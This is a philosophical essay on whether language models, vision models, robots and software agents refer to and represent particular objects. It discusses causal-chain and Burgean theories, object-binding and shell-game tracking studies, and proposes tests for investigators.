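Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes this claim about design. Models represent words as lists of numbers derived from statistics, which may not be how people represent them. A text-only model also cannot do everything that people do with words, such as look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Green also thinks Koch overlooks implicit intentions. If a speaker told us that she had no intention of referring to anyone by "Obama", we would doubt that she had referred to him.

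The differences in how models process words don't seem to weaken Koch's argument much, since it only requires that names keep their reference. A person blind from birth can refer to a red ball without seeing its colour. Green's point about implicit intentions is more serious for human speakers, but Koch could accept it and still hold that a model's design serves the same purpose.

Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, makes a stronger objection. He argues that training uses texts only as data about which sequences of words are probable, just as somebody counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books can ignore what Kant and Ayer meant. He therefore denies that models join Kripke's chains at all. His account of training relies partly on ChatGPT's answers about how it works, which mostly restate public documentation. Those answers describe next-token prediction accurately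 enough, but they don't settle whether prediction can pass on a name's reference.

A photocopier also responds only to marks on paper, and the names in its copies still refer. Wheeler could answthat the photocopier reproduces a particular name, whereas a count of "and" reproduces nothing. Training seems to fall between the two. It doesn't preserve particular occurrences of "Shakespeare", but the trained model produces the name again, mostly in sentences that fit the same man. If everybody had always called him "Arden", the model would output "Arden". This dependence on earlier use seems enough for a name to keep its reference, so Koch's conclusion is plausible even though training is very different from hearing a name from somebody.

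### Grammar, design and readers

Green agrees that the names in a model's output refer, but for a different reason. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Suppose Green utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, but treats the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. He has still uttered Swahili words, and together they mean that the dog barks. If dust happened to settle in the same shape, it would contain no words. Since models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they also produce real words with their usual meanings.

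This argument has the advantage of covering words such as "if" and "every", which nobody introduced by naming an object. It is less helpful with names that have several bearers. Green's example is a model whose training texts use "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Onassis. He says the name will be ambiguous in the model's output, and the context will often show which man it refers to. But we still need something like Kripke's chain to explain why the name refers to these two men.

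Wheeler explains the meaning of a model's output through its designers' intentions. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display of 70.3 degrees can be true because its designers meant it to show the temperature. Developers likewise design models to give true and relevant answers by drawing on human texts. Wheeler adds that if an exact duplicate of a model arose by accident, without training on human texts, its outputs wouldn't be true or false.

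Lederman and Mahowald doubt that designers' intentions matter this much. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning. Wheeler could reply that both teams relied on human texts, but then the history of those texts seems to matter more than the purpose of the model.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) agree that externalism can explain how AI systems refer, but think the standard versions are too closely tied to human beings. As Lederman and Mahowald describe their proposal, a system's output can be meaningful because of how readers would understand it. The system's designers would not have to supply the meaning. But a reader would understand words the wind had blown into the sand equally well, and most of us would say those words mean nothing.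 Cappelen and Dever would need to explain how a model's output differs from the words in the sand without appealing to the states of whatever produced them.

### Derivative reference and new names

According to Lederman and Mahowald, when a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name has basic reference, which only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same name on a printed or photocopied page has derivative reference, meaning that it refers only because of what the biographer wrote. Their paper examines "bibliotechnism", the view that language models are a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. If this view is right, any words in a model's output that refer do so derivatively.

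Models produce many sentences that nobody has written before, so a defender of bibliotechnism has to explain how a new sentence can get its meaning from old ones. Lederman and Mahowald build up to an answer using simpler programs. A program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts can produce a "Shakespeare" that refers to Shakespeare. If it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words would refer but wouldn't form a meaningful sentence, because their arrangement would be accidental. A program that replaces the name in an existing sentence with another name might output "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure.

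A sentence can be grammatical without being meaningful, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. Lederman and Mahowald therefore appeal to intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would very likely produce gibberish. They conclude that a model's new sentence can inherit from the training texts both what its names refer to and how its parts fit together.

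New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, had a role in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the training texts probably never use it for him. In a second task, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and then describe it using those names. Because the picture is new, the training texts can't contain names for its parts. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this task, but they didn't measure how well.

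They then look for human intentions that could give the new names a derivative reference. These intentions might come from people who rate a model's answers during training, but models without this training can probably do the task too. The prompt's author might intend the new name to stand for whoever the model describes, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random text generator had produced the prompt. They also raise doubts about the intentions of designers and readers, and suggest a simpler explanation, that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists hold that something has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well, so on their view this is evidence that models have both.

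One conversation doesn't show that the model ever settled on Robespierre. It may have produced one likely fact after another until the facts roughly fitted him. The pamphlet sounds more like *What Is the Third Estate?* by the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. To find out, an investigator could stop the model after its first fact, ask who Marion Starlight is and repeat this many times from the same point. If the answers varied between Robespierre, Danton and Sieyès, the model probably hadn't settled on anyone yet. If the answer was always Robespierre, the investigator could use activation patching to check whether the same information about him also affected the later facts.

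### Referential profiles

A chain explains which man a name refers to, but not how the model uses the name. Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) tries to explain that use. Rhee proposes that a name refers through a "referential profile" rather than through a hook between one word and one thing. For people, this profile is an organised set of descriptions, memories, inferences and ways of correcting mistakes that all lead to the same thing. The profile for Paris helps a speaker connect the city with France and the Louvre, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, and correct somebody who calls it the capital of Germany. Rhee argues that models can inherit part of such a profile from text, although they lack the memories and experiences.

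To explain how a model stores and uses this profile, Rhee describes how it scores each token v that could come next:

z_v = ⟨h, e_v⟩ + b_v

Here h is the list of numbers the model has computed from the text so far, e_v is the list it has learned for token v, and b_v is a learned constant. The inner product ⟨h, e_v⟩ is large when the two lists point in a similar direction. For example, h should align closely with the list for "France" after "Paris is the capital of", and with the lists for other tokens after a sentence about Texas.

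The model turns these scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction error, L. The effect of each score on the error is:

∂L/∂z_v = p(v | h) − 1 if v is the token that actually came next

∂L/∂z_v = p(v | h) for every other token

Training therefore raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. A sentence about the capital of France strengthens the link between "Paris" and "France", and also makes "Louvre" and "Texas" less likely in that context. Other sentences make those words more likely elsewhere. Rhee argues that these adjustments gradually spread the profile of Paris across the model's weights.

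Rhee reports no new experiments and describes the available evidence as indirect. In the main example, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified this feature, the model produced text related to the bridge in many contexts. Rhee also cites Dai and colleagues (2022), who found "knowledge neurons" in BERT that contribute to the model's answers about particular facts. A third study, from 2026, found internal representations of emotion concepts that affect a model's behaviour.

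These results are good evidence that a model can treat "Golden Gate Bridge" as more than three separate words. They are weaker evidence that the feature is about the bridge in San Francisco. A model trained on Twin-Earth texts about an identical bridge could have the same feature, so the history of the texts would have to link it to one bridge rather than the other. Profiles are therefore more useful for testing whether a model has something like a record of an object than for identifying that object.

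### A word that refers without a de re state

Even if a model's names refer, we can't conclude that the model represents the things they name. The name on the photocopied page, for example, refers to Shakespeare, but the page itself doesn't represent him as a poet or as anything else. Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, asks what the words refer to and sets aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

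In Green's example of the same point, he utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it. We can report that he said those words, but not that he said that the dog barks. The latter would require what Austin called a locutionary act, which involves knowing what the words mean. Green takes no position on whether models perform such acts. An evaluator who has established only that a model's words refer should therefore report "the output contains a name for Shakespeare", and needs further evidence to report "the model represents Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet*".

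Understanding a name may not be enough for a singular thought either. Goodman doubts the view, held by many philosophers, that anyone who picks up a name in conversation can then have singular thoughts about its bearer, because it is unclear how using a name could give someone this ability. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Luke, for example, has the trivial belief that Peano is the person people call "Peano". If Luke thinks only of whoever people call by that name, his thought picks out Peano by description, even though the word in his text message refers to Peano through the chain.

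Burge's theory is more favourable to Luke, and perhaps to models. Only "autonomously" de re states exclude reliance on other people's perception, so a model's inability to perceive doesn't rule out de re states about Shakespeare. But to attribute such a state to a model, an evaluator would need evidence that the model uses an internal record when it processes the name, and that this record isn't just a set of conditions that anybody might meet.

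To test this last point, an investigator could correct a model's information about a man, much as the engineer corrected the robots' records. Suppose she trains a model on several texts whose only claim about Pell, an otherwise unknown man, is that he designed the clock tower at Ellery. She then tells the model that, according to new research, a woman named Amsel designed the tower and Pell had nothing to do with it. If the model's record means only "the designer of the clock tower", the model should treat "Pell" as another name for Amsel or drop the record. If the record has a place for an object, the model should answer that Pell was a man wrongly credited with the tower.

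A model could still pass by using the description "the person named Pell", so the investigator could add that Pell's real name was Bell and that a clerk had misspelled it. Mandelkern and Linzen mention a similar possibility for Peano, whose contemporaries might all have called him something else. If the model keeps the record and corrects both the name and the claim about the tower, neither can be what ties the record's entries together. As with the robot's corrected record, this wouldn't show that the record is about anything real.

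### Four cases

The following cases assume that the model has representational states and, where an object record is relevant, that it has passed tests for one. The causal-chain theorist asks what a word in the output refers to, the Burgean asks whether the model's state is de re, and the liberal asks whether that state is a singular representation. Because their questions differ, a causal-chain theorist and a Burgean can give different answers without disagreeing.

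| Words in the model's output | Causal-chain theorist | Burgean | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shakespeare", learned from training texts | Refers, if training counts as a link | Possibly de re, by relying on people who saw him | Singular |
| "Marion Starlight", coined by the model | Refers to Robespierre, if the model had settled on him | Same answer as for the model's state about Robespierre | Singular, if the name has a bearer |
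| "The heaviest parcel in the van" | Fits one parcel, but no chain leads to it | Not de re about the parcel | Descriptive, unless the model introduces a name for the parcel |
| "Your", in a reply to the person typing | Refers through the conversation, without a chain of names | Possibly de re, if the state is about the writer and not just the text | Singular |

A causal-chain theorist who accepts Koch's argument will say that a model's use of "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, while one who insists on Kripke's intention to follow other people's usage will say that it doesn't. A Burgean won't object that the model is too far from Shakespeare, since centuries of testimony separate us from him too. It is harder for the Burgean to decide whether the model's record depends in the right way on the people who saw him, or only contains descriptions that come from them. Wheeler's view that ChatGPT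 in effect treats names as very detailed descriptions is a reason to doubt that the record depends on those people in the right way. A liberal doesn't need to settle this, because liberals don't require a special link between a thinker and an object.

The model coined the name "Marion Starlight", so the name has no earlier reference to inherit. But Koch thinks that a model could in principle introduce a name by description, and that its users could then pick it up. If the model had settled on Robespierre, the new name is a second label for a record it already had, and the Burgean will ask how it got that record. If the model only combined facts, the name refers to whoever fits them. There may be no such person, since the person who wrote the famous pamphlet and the man who died in the Thermidorian Reaction may be different people. In that case, the liberal has no object for the representation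 to be about.

A building manager types that a van has arrived with parcels of different weights, and the model replies, "Put the heaviest parcel at the bottom." Nobody has told the model anything about that specific parcel. The reply would have been the same whichever parcel was heaviest, so the Burgean denies that the model's state is de re about it. The state might be de re about the van, because the manager has seen the van and told the model about it. The liberal can agree that the model's representation of the parcel is descriptive. If the model adds "call it H", the causal-chain theorist can say that "H" now refers to the parcel, and a liberal can accept a singular representation of it. The Burgean still denies that the model's state is de re about the parcel.

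A user, Mrs Okafor, asks a model, "Has my parcel come?" without giving her name. In the reply "Your parcel is at the desk", "your" refers to her because the model is answering her. No chain of earlier uses connects the word to her in particular. If she signs her message "Ngozi", the model can also pick up her name from her. Koch points out that most current models aren't trained on their users' prompts, so a reference acquired this way lasts only for that chat.

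Wheeler gives an example that shows how to determine which person such a name refers to. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to whichever of them filled in the form that the computer is using, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. An evaluator should likewise trace "Ngozi" to the message in which it arrived, not to what the model has learned about other people with that name.

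The Burgean has a stronger case here than in the other cases in one respect, because Mrs Okafor is affecting the model's state now, and the model may be able to register directly from what she types that she is worried. But only text reaches the model. Someone who reads an anonymous letter can think about "whoever wrote this" without having a de re thought about the writer. The Burgean would need evidence that the model's state is about Mrs Okafor herself, and not just about the messages or "whoever sent them". The liberal will accept that the model has a singular representation of her without this evidence, provided that a person, not a program, is typing.

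Suppose Mrs Okafor's son takes over the keyboard halfway through the chat and asks, "Can you hold my parcel until Friday?" The model will probably add his request to the information it has about her. In its next reply, "your parcel" will refer to the son's parcel, but most of the information behind that reply will have come from his mother.

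## Testing systems with cameras, bodies or software tools

A language model that receives only typed text has little evidence of the change when Mrs Okafor's son takes over the keyboard from her. A camera above the desk would help, because they look different, but it only gives the model more numbers. An investigator testing a robot or a video model therefore has to find out whether its states represent the things in front of the camera or merely vary with the signal.

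### When a signal becomes perception

In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge distinguishes perceiving from merely registering information. An amoeba's response to light registers information about its surroundings, but he doesn't count it as perception. The same pattern on a retina or a camera chip could have many different causes, and a perceiver has to deal with this ambiguity.

Some simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose the delivery robot's camera has a focal length of 800 pixels. A box of width W at distance Z then spans about w pixels in the image:

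w = 800 × W / Z

A box 0.5 m wide spans 200 pixels in a robot's camera image from 2 m away and 100 pixels from 4 m away. A box 0.25 m wide also spans 100 pixels from 2 m away. So the signal from a box changes as the robot approaches it, and different boxes can produce the same signal.

Perceptual constancies are capacities to represent a thing or a property as the same despite large changes in stimulation. Size constancy allows a perceiver to represent a box as equally wide from two distances, and colour constancy allows the perceiver to represent its colour as the same after somebody turns on a lamp. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge considers constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. They remain central to his account in *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022).

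If the robot brakes whenever a shape spans more than 200 pixels, the pixel count alone explains its braking. But suppose it estimates distance with a second camera and stores a width of 0.5 m wherever it views the box from. To explain why such different images lead to the same entry, we have to mention the box's width. We can also say when the entry is wrong about the box, such as when a mirror distorts the distance estimate and the robot stores 0.9 m.

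According to the same review, Burge holds that philosophers can contrive to attribute accuracy and error to a simpler device such as a thermostat, but that doing so adds nothing to the explanation of what it does. If someone holds a match near the thermostat and the heating goes off, we could say that the thermostat misrepresented the room's temperature, but we could equally well say that the match warmed its sensor. Chalmers accepts that thermostats represent temperatures, but he uses a more permissive notion of representation, so he and Burge aren't simply contradicting each other.

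Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan proposed to explain error through biological function, so that a state is inaccurate when it fails to do what it evolved to do. Burge replies that being accurate is different from being useful. An animal might benefit from a predator detector that goes off too often, if the false alarms also made it stronger and more agile. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge says that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done". Likewise, a robot that marks every box as fragile may break fewer parcels than one that marks them accurately, so a low breakage rate is poor evidence that the marks are correct.

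Burge developed his account for animals, and it is debatable whether a robot could satisfy its conditions. He attributes perception to whole individuals that act in a coordinated way, and he thinks that what a state represents depends on causal relations in the individual's learning or its species' evolution. A robot moves and has a training history, so these conditions don't obviously exclude it. If perceptual constancies are sufficient for perception, it would be arbitrary to deny that a robot perceives merely because somebody built it. A program that labels photographs on a server is a harder case, because its states may not belong to any individual.

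In the interview, Burge also describes how psychologists test what a perceptual state represents. The perceiver must be able to discriminate the thing or property, and this ability must be part of its constancies. An investigator can apply both requirements to a robot, although they are easiest to apply to vision. One of the review's objections is that Burge relies too heavily on vision. It is less obvious what would count as a constancy for a sensor that weighs parcels.

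However, size constancy doesn't show which box the robot represents, because the robot could store 0.5 m for each of two identical boxes and then lose track of which was which.

### Pengi and the anchored parcel

Roboticists faced this problem long before neural networks could label photographs. In 1987, Philip Agre and David Chapman described Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi used representations like "the block I'm pushing" and "the bee on the other side of this block", whereas most programs of the time gave each object a name, such as block-17. Agre and Chapman later called this approach deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here".

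If the penguin leaves one block and starts pushing another, "the block I'm pushing" stands for the new block. One rule therefore works for every block, and the program doesn't have to identify which one it is dealing with. But a system with only such representations couldn't represent that the bee chasing it now is the one that chased it a minute ago.

Whether these representations are de re depends on how Pengi finds the object. If it searches the screen for whatever meets the condition "is chasing me", it uses a description that mentions the penguin. Pengi could also place a visual marker on an object and keep it there as the object moved. The marker comes closer to Burge's contextual relation, since it is connected to the bee by tracking rather than by a condition that the bee meets.

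Around 2000, Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti named a related problem perceptual anchoring, which is how a robot creates and maintains the link between a symbol and the sensor data that come from the same object. An anchor has three parts. For the delivery robot, they might be the symbol "parcel-7" in its planner, a region of the current camera image, and an estimate of the parcel's position, size and colour. Coradeschi and Saffiotti described three operations on anchors:

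1. To *find* the parcel, the robot looks for something that matches the planner's description and creates the anchor.
2. To *track* it, the robot updates the anchor while the parcel stays in view.
3. To *reacquire* it after losing sight of it, the robot predicts where the parcel should be and how it should look, then searches for a match.

The robot relies on descriptions both to find an object and to reacquire it, so it would also accept a lookalike in the predicted place. An anchor can therefore stay attached to one parcel while the robot tracks it along a corridor, then attach to another after the robot turns a corner. An investigator should test continuous tracking separately from reacquisition after a gap.

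Robots that use neural networks need something similar. Vision-language-action policies, which turn images and instructions into movements, usually keep information about objects in their activations, where engineers have trouble inspecting it. *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA* (2026) proposes adding explicit records for roles such as "target" and "destination", and updating them as the robot walks, grasps and puts things down. The records persist like anchors but have roles like Pengi's representations. If a new instruction makes another box the target, an investigator should check that the target record hasn't kept the old box's weight.

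### Which parts of an image belong together

To follow a box, a system must first separate it from the wall behind it. A vision transformer, a common type of image model, divides a picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict from two patches' lists whether the patches belonged to the same object. On DINOv2-Large, which was trained on unlabeled images, the best probe was right 90.2% of the time. Always guessing "different objects" would have scored 72.6%. Accuracy was only 76.3% for a model trained to reconstruct missing parts of images.

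Li and colleagues also made a picture containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe increasingly separated the individual cars towards the middle of the network, but tended to group all the red cars together in later layers. An investigator who probed only the last layer could conclude that the model had never distinguished the individual cars.

To test whether the signal mattered, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the activations that carried it. A measure of how well the model's output outlined individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and supplying the correct groupings raised it to 37.0%. This suggests that the signal is useful for separating objects, though Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it causes better performance.

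Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal fades with distance. In DINOv3, a newer model, the average probability that a probe gave to two patches belonging together fell, for large objects, from 0.74 for close patches to 0.50 for the most distant ones. The probes were also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two objects of different kinds. Comparing the patches by similarity alone produced a gap of only about 5 to 6 points, so similar appearance doesn't explain all of the difference.

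This signal is therefore least useful to a robot facing two identical boxes, which is when the robot most needs it. Even a perfect signal would only group the patches within one picture, so it wouldn't show which box was which in the next picture.

### Following one cup among several

In a shell game, somebody hides a ball under one of several identical cups and moves the cups around. No single frame of the shuffle shows where the ball is, so a viewer has to follow the right cup. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, generated videos of this kind, along with a version in which the viewer follows a playing card. They made sure that it was always possible to follow an object by limiting its movement:

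2d < Δ

Here d is the furthest any object moves between two frames, and Δ is the smallest distance between any two objects. If d is less than Δ/2, the cup nearest to a given cup's old position in the next frame is always the same cup, so a viewer who sees enough frames can track each cup without recognising it by its looks.

Liu and Lee also checked an older set of real cup videos and found that many contained transparent or distinctive cups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the whole set but only 31% on shuffles of three identical cups, where guessing would score 33%. It had apparently been relying on a description, picking out the right cup by its appearance. On their own videos, with three objects and five swaps, every existing model they tested scored close to chance. Most could locate the ball if nobody moved the cups, but accuracy fell sharply after a single swap.

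Newer models have done better. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, report that GPT-6.1 correctly answered all 100 of Liu and Lee's questions and 92.5% of the questions about 107 real cup videos. It still scored 91.3% when they mirrored the videos, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. Open models from eight families scored between 22% and 40% on the generated videos.

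Yang and colleagues then built a system that keeps track of the cups outside the model. It works as follows:

1. Tracking software gives each cup a number and follows it through the video.
2. A vision-language model looks at a clip with these numbers drawn on it and says which cup the ball was under just after someone hid it.
3. The system looks up where that numbered cup ended, and the model answers from this information without seeing the shuffle again.

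The system answered every question correctly with an open model that had scored 28% on both kinds of generated video. When Yang and colleagues asked the model where the ball was at the end instead of just after it disappeared, the score for cups fell back to 28%. When they supplied the correct tracking information but also showed the video again, the score fell to 38%. The model's poor reading of the shuffle evidently overrode the correct position.

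Track number 2 stays with one cup without describing it, even though every cup fits the same description. In this way it is like the place for an object that distinguished the two delivery robots' records. But it depends on the tracking software. In one real video, two hands crossed over the cups and two track numbers ended up on the same cup. GPT-6.1 did very well by itself but scored only 71.0% on the real videos when it had to rely on the tracker.

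A model that scores well on short cup games can still do badly on longer ones. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning scored 96% on games with five swaps but 34% on games with sixteen. GPT-6 Sol fell only from 84% to 78%, so testing only five swaps would have hidden its advantage on longer games.

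Ye and colleagues explain why the task is hard for a model that answers without writing out its reasoning. The result of each swap depends on the one before, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to combine them. In a small open model they had trained on shell games, the ball's position appeared one attention layer deeper for about every two swaps, and the layers ran out after about ten swaps. They changed the model so that each attention layer could use its own earlier output. The changed model scored 91% with sixteen cup swaps after training on no more than eight, and 99% on games with fifty swaps after training on no more than thirty.

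They also copied the changed model's stored state from game B into game A halfway through. Then 98% of its answers about game A followed the state from game B. This is good evidence that the model uses the state and doesn't just carry information that a probe can find. It also shows that the state needn't come from the ball in the video the model is processing. Someone who read only the answers would have taken them for ordinary mistakes.

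On a broader video test, the changed model did better on questions about the situation after an action but lost 7.7 points on questions about the order of events. Ye and colleagues conclude that it keeps the latest state and overwrites earlier details. Those details could include the moment when the ball went under the cup, which an investigator would need to find out where the state came from.

### Objects out of sight

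A system has to keep representing an object that it can't see, even when there are no lookalikes. Xie and Alanwar tested this in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) using V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder turns the visible parts of a video into activations and whose predictor fills in the activations for the missing parts.

Xie and Alanwar made pairs of short videos in which a moving ball either carried on or vanished. They hid the region where the two videos differed and checked which video the predictor's output for that region resembled more. As a control, they ran the same test on scenes that never contained a ball.

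In ViT-H, one of three model sizes tested, the predictor's output was closer to the video with the ball in 92% of scenes when the ball had just disappeared from view. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was 0%. If the ball had stopped moving before it disappeared, the figure averaged 41%. Copying the last visible activations would have scored 97–98%.

A probe on the encoder could still identify what was in a closed box three and a half seconds after it closed, but the same probe detected the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs after half a second. The predictor didn't use the encoder's information about the ball to fill in the scene. A faint trace of the ball remained in the predictor's output, too weak to make the comparison favour the ball.

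Training changed this, but the effect depended on the kind of training. After one kind of training on natural videos, the predictor mostly treated a hidden moving ball as if it had stopped where it was last visible. After 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes with containers, it predicted the ball inside the box every time. The same training raised the model's score on a test of intuitive physics from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training without containers also raised it. A good physics score is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

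A system that treats hidden objects as stationary would pass many tests of object permanence. *iSEE* (2026) therefore includes a control that freezes the model's estimate at the object's last visible position. In one of its test videos, a cone comes down over an object and carries it across the scene. To do better than the frozen estimate, a system has to connect the object's movement with the cone's.

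To act on the right object, a robot may need to remember what it saw earlier. *Where Memory Belongs* (2026) points out that a robot can't tell from its current camera images and joint positions alone that something covered an object. Two robots could receive identical images of three cups and need to reach for different ones because they had seen different things earlier. In *MemoryVAM* (2026), a robot with a memory of earlier images succeeded in 75% of its attempts at a real shell game, while the performance of a policy without memory collapsed on tasks where the image didn't show how far the robot had got. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that another kind of memory raised average success on four real tasks from 37.5% to 62.5%. The biggest gains came on tasks that required counting repeated actions, but the robot still failed when someone swapped the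 cups. Remembering what to do next and remembering which cup is which seem to be different abilities, and an average over several tasks can hide the difference.

### Two cups on a table

In this invented example, a robot has seen someone put a key under one of two identical cups. Record K is about the cup with the key, and record E is about the empty one. The robot predicts that K's cup is 1.00 m along the table and E's is at 1.40 m. The error in each predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The camera briefly loses sight of the table, then detects cups at 1.05 m and 1.38 m.

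To match the cups to the records, the tracker divides each error by the standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. A smaller total means a better match.

K at 1.05 m and E at 1.38 m: (0.05 / 0.05)² + (−0.02 / 0.05)² = 1.00 + 0.16 = 1.16

K at 1.38 m and E at 1.05 m: (0.38 / 0.05)² + (−0.35 / 0.05)² = 57.76 + 49.00 = 106.76

The tracker chooses the pairing with the total of 1.16. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the detections are about 10²³ times more probable under this pairing than under the other.

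But these figures depend on each cup having stayed near its predicted position. Suppose someone secretly exchanged the cups during the gap, sliding the key along with its cup, and put each roughly where the other had been. Because the cups look the same, the camera would return the same kind of detections, and we couldn't tell from them whether an exchange took place. If someone exchanges the cups in one gap out of ten, the tracker will choose the wrong pairing about one time in ten, however low its total. The exchange violates Liu and Lee's condition. With the cups 0.40 m apart, matching each cup to the nearest prediction is safe only if both move less than 0.20 m between frames, and the exchange moved both much further.

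After the exchange, record K contains the entries "holds a key" and "at 1.05 m". The key is really under the cup at 1.38 m. Which cup the record is about depends on how we choose:

| What determines the object | Cup that record K is about | "Holds a key" | "At 1.05 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original source | The cup now at 1.38 m | True | False |
| The current source | The cup now at 1.05 m | False | True |
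| The best-fitting description | Either, depending on which entry counts for more | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

Without the exchange, all three methods would have picked the same cup, so ordinary tests of the tracker couldn't have distinguished them.

Until the camera sees the table again, the record is best taken to refer to the cup it came from, since it contains nothing from the other cup. Once the tracker records the new position, the record combines information from both cups, and the evaluator shouldn't insist that it is about only one. She can report that "holds a key" came from one cup and "at 1.05 m" from the other, which is more useful to the engineer than a general verdict. If the robot lifts the empty cup when someone asks for the key, its mistake was in matching the cups, not in seeing where the key went.

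Picking the cup that best fits the robot's description gives the least stable answer. If the robot had also recorded that the cup stood beside a spoon, and the spoon hadn't moved, the empty cup might then be the better fit. It would be odd if a detail about a spoon could change which cup the robot had been representing all along.

### A file's name and an open file

Software agents can make the same kind of mistake without a camera. Suppose an agent, a language model that can run programs, is working on a Linux computer with a file called orders.txt. It can reach the file by a path or through a file handle. A path, such as /depot/orders.txt, gives the file's name and location. A file handle is a number, such as 3, that the operating system gives a program when it opens a file.

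While the agent has the file open, another program creates a new list of orders and moves it to the same path. The path now leads to the new file, but handle 3 still leads to the old one. The old file no longer has a name, but the operating system keeps its contents until every program using it has closed it.

A path therefore works like "the parcel at door 3", since it picks out whatever is in that place. A handle stays with the file the program opened. The agent could also store a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. That would work like a detailed description, because an exact copy of the file would also match it.

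The handle resembles a demonstrative. The number 3 doesn't describe the file, and in another program the same number may lead to a different file, just as "this" picks out different things for different speakers. The operating system connects the number to the file through an entry it made when the program opened the file.

On Burge's view, anything that represents an object must also represent it as being some way, and handle 3 doesn't attribute anything to the file. The handle also can't be inaccurate. Using it after the program has closed the file produces an error message, but the handle doesn't misrepresent the file. It supplies something like the contextual relation in Burge's account without the attribution, so it isn't a de re state by itself.

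A larger state that includes the handle comes closer to de re representation. Suppose the agent stores "the file open at handle 3 lists today's orders". This attributes something to a particular file and could be false of it. But reading bytes through a handle isn't obviously the kind of competence Burge has in mind, since the program reads whatever bytes the operating system returns and doesn't have to overcome any ambiguity about their source. A defender of the agent could reply that this ambiguity is a problem for eyes and cameras, and that reliable access to an object shouldn't count against a system. That seems a reasonable objection to making constancies necessary for all de re representation, but the bare handle still attributes nothing to the file.

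Language model agents often keep only a file's path. A tool opens the file, returns its text and closes it, so the agent has no file handle at the next step. If orders.txt has changed since the agent read it, deleting line 12 may remove an order the agent has never seen. A careful agent would check for changes first, but a matching checksum would show only that the contents were the same, not that it was the same file.

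### Controls for the investigator

To test whether the delivery robot represents a box or only responds to a signal, the investigator can first vary the signal without moving the box, by changing the lighting and having the robot look from several distances and angles. The robot should keep a single record with roughly the same size and colour. A faulty program that always outputs "brown, 0.5 m wide" would pass this test too, so she also needs to change the object while keeping the signal nearly the same. A box half as wide at half the distance spans the same number of pixels, but the robot should record a different width.

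Next, she swaps two identical boxes. If she does this slowly and in full view, each record should follow its own box. If she does it behind a screen, the records will probably end up on the wrong boxes, but she shouldn't count this as a tracking failure, because no camera could have prevented it. The hidden swap shows which entries came from which box. For a software agent, she can replace a file while the agent has it open and, in a separate test, edit the contents of the same file. A handle should still lead to the old file after the replacement and show the new contents after the edit.

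She can also cut the sensor link by covering the camera or turning off the agent's access to its files. A record that vanishes at once was only a response to the current signal. If the record survives, she should compare it with a frozen copy of the last observation, as *iSEE* does, and with a run in which there was never an object, as Xie and Alanwar do. If a box travels in a lift while the camera is off, a robot that saw it enter and knows where the lift is going could locate it more accurately than the frozen copy does. A robot that predicts a box behind every closed door would make the same prediction in the run with no box.

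Finally, she can record the camera's input and play it back the next day, after someone has taken the box away. If the software starts in the same state and nothing else differs, it should go through the same states as before. No box is in front of the camera this time, so those states alone don't establish present contact with one. If a trace of an object is enough for reference, the replayed states may still be about yesterday's box, much as a photograph is. If she had made the recording with computer graphics, there would be no such box for them to be about.

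Replay is harder with a robot that can move. When the robot turns its camera left, a real box shifts right in the image, but a recorded box stays where the recording puts it. A robot that compares its movements with what it sees could detect the mismatch and stop updating the record. To keep the input convincing, the investigator would need a simulator that changes the picture whenever the robot moves.
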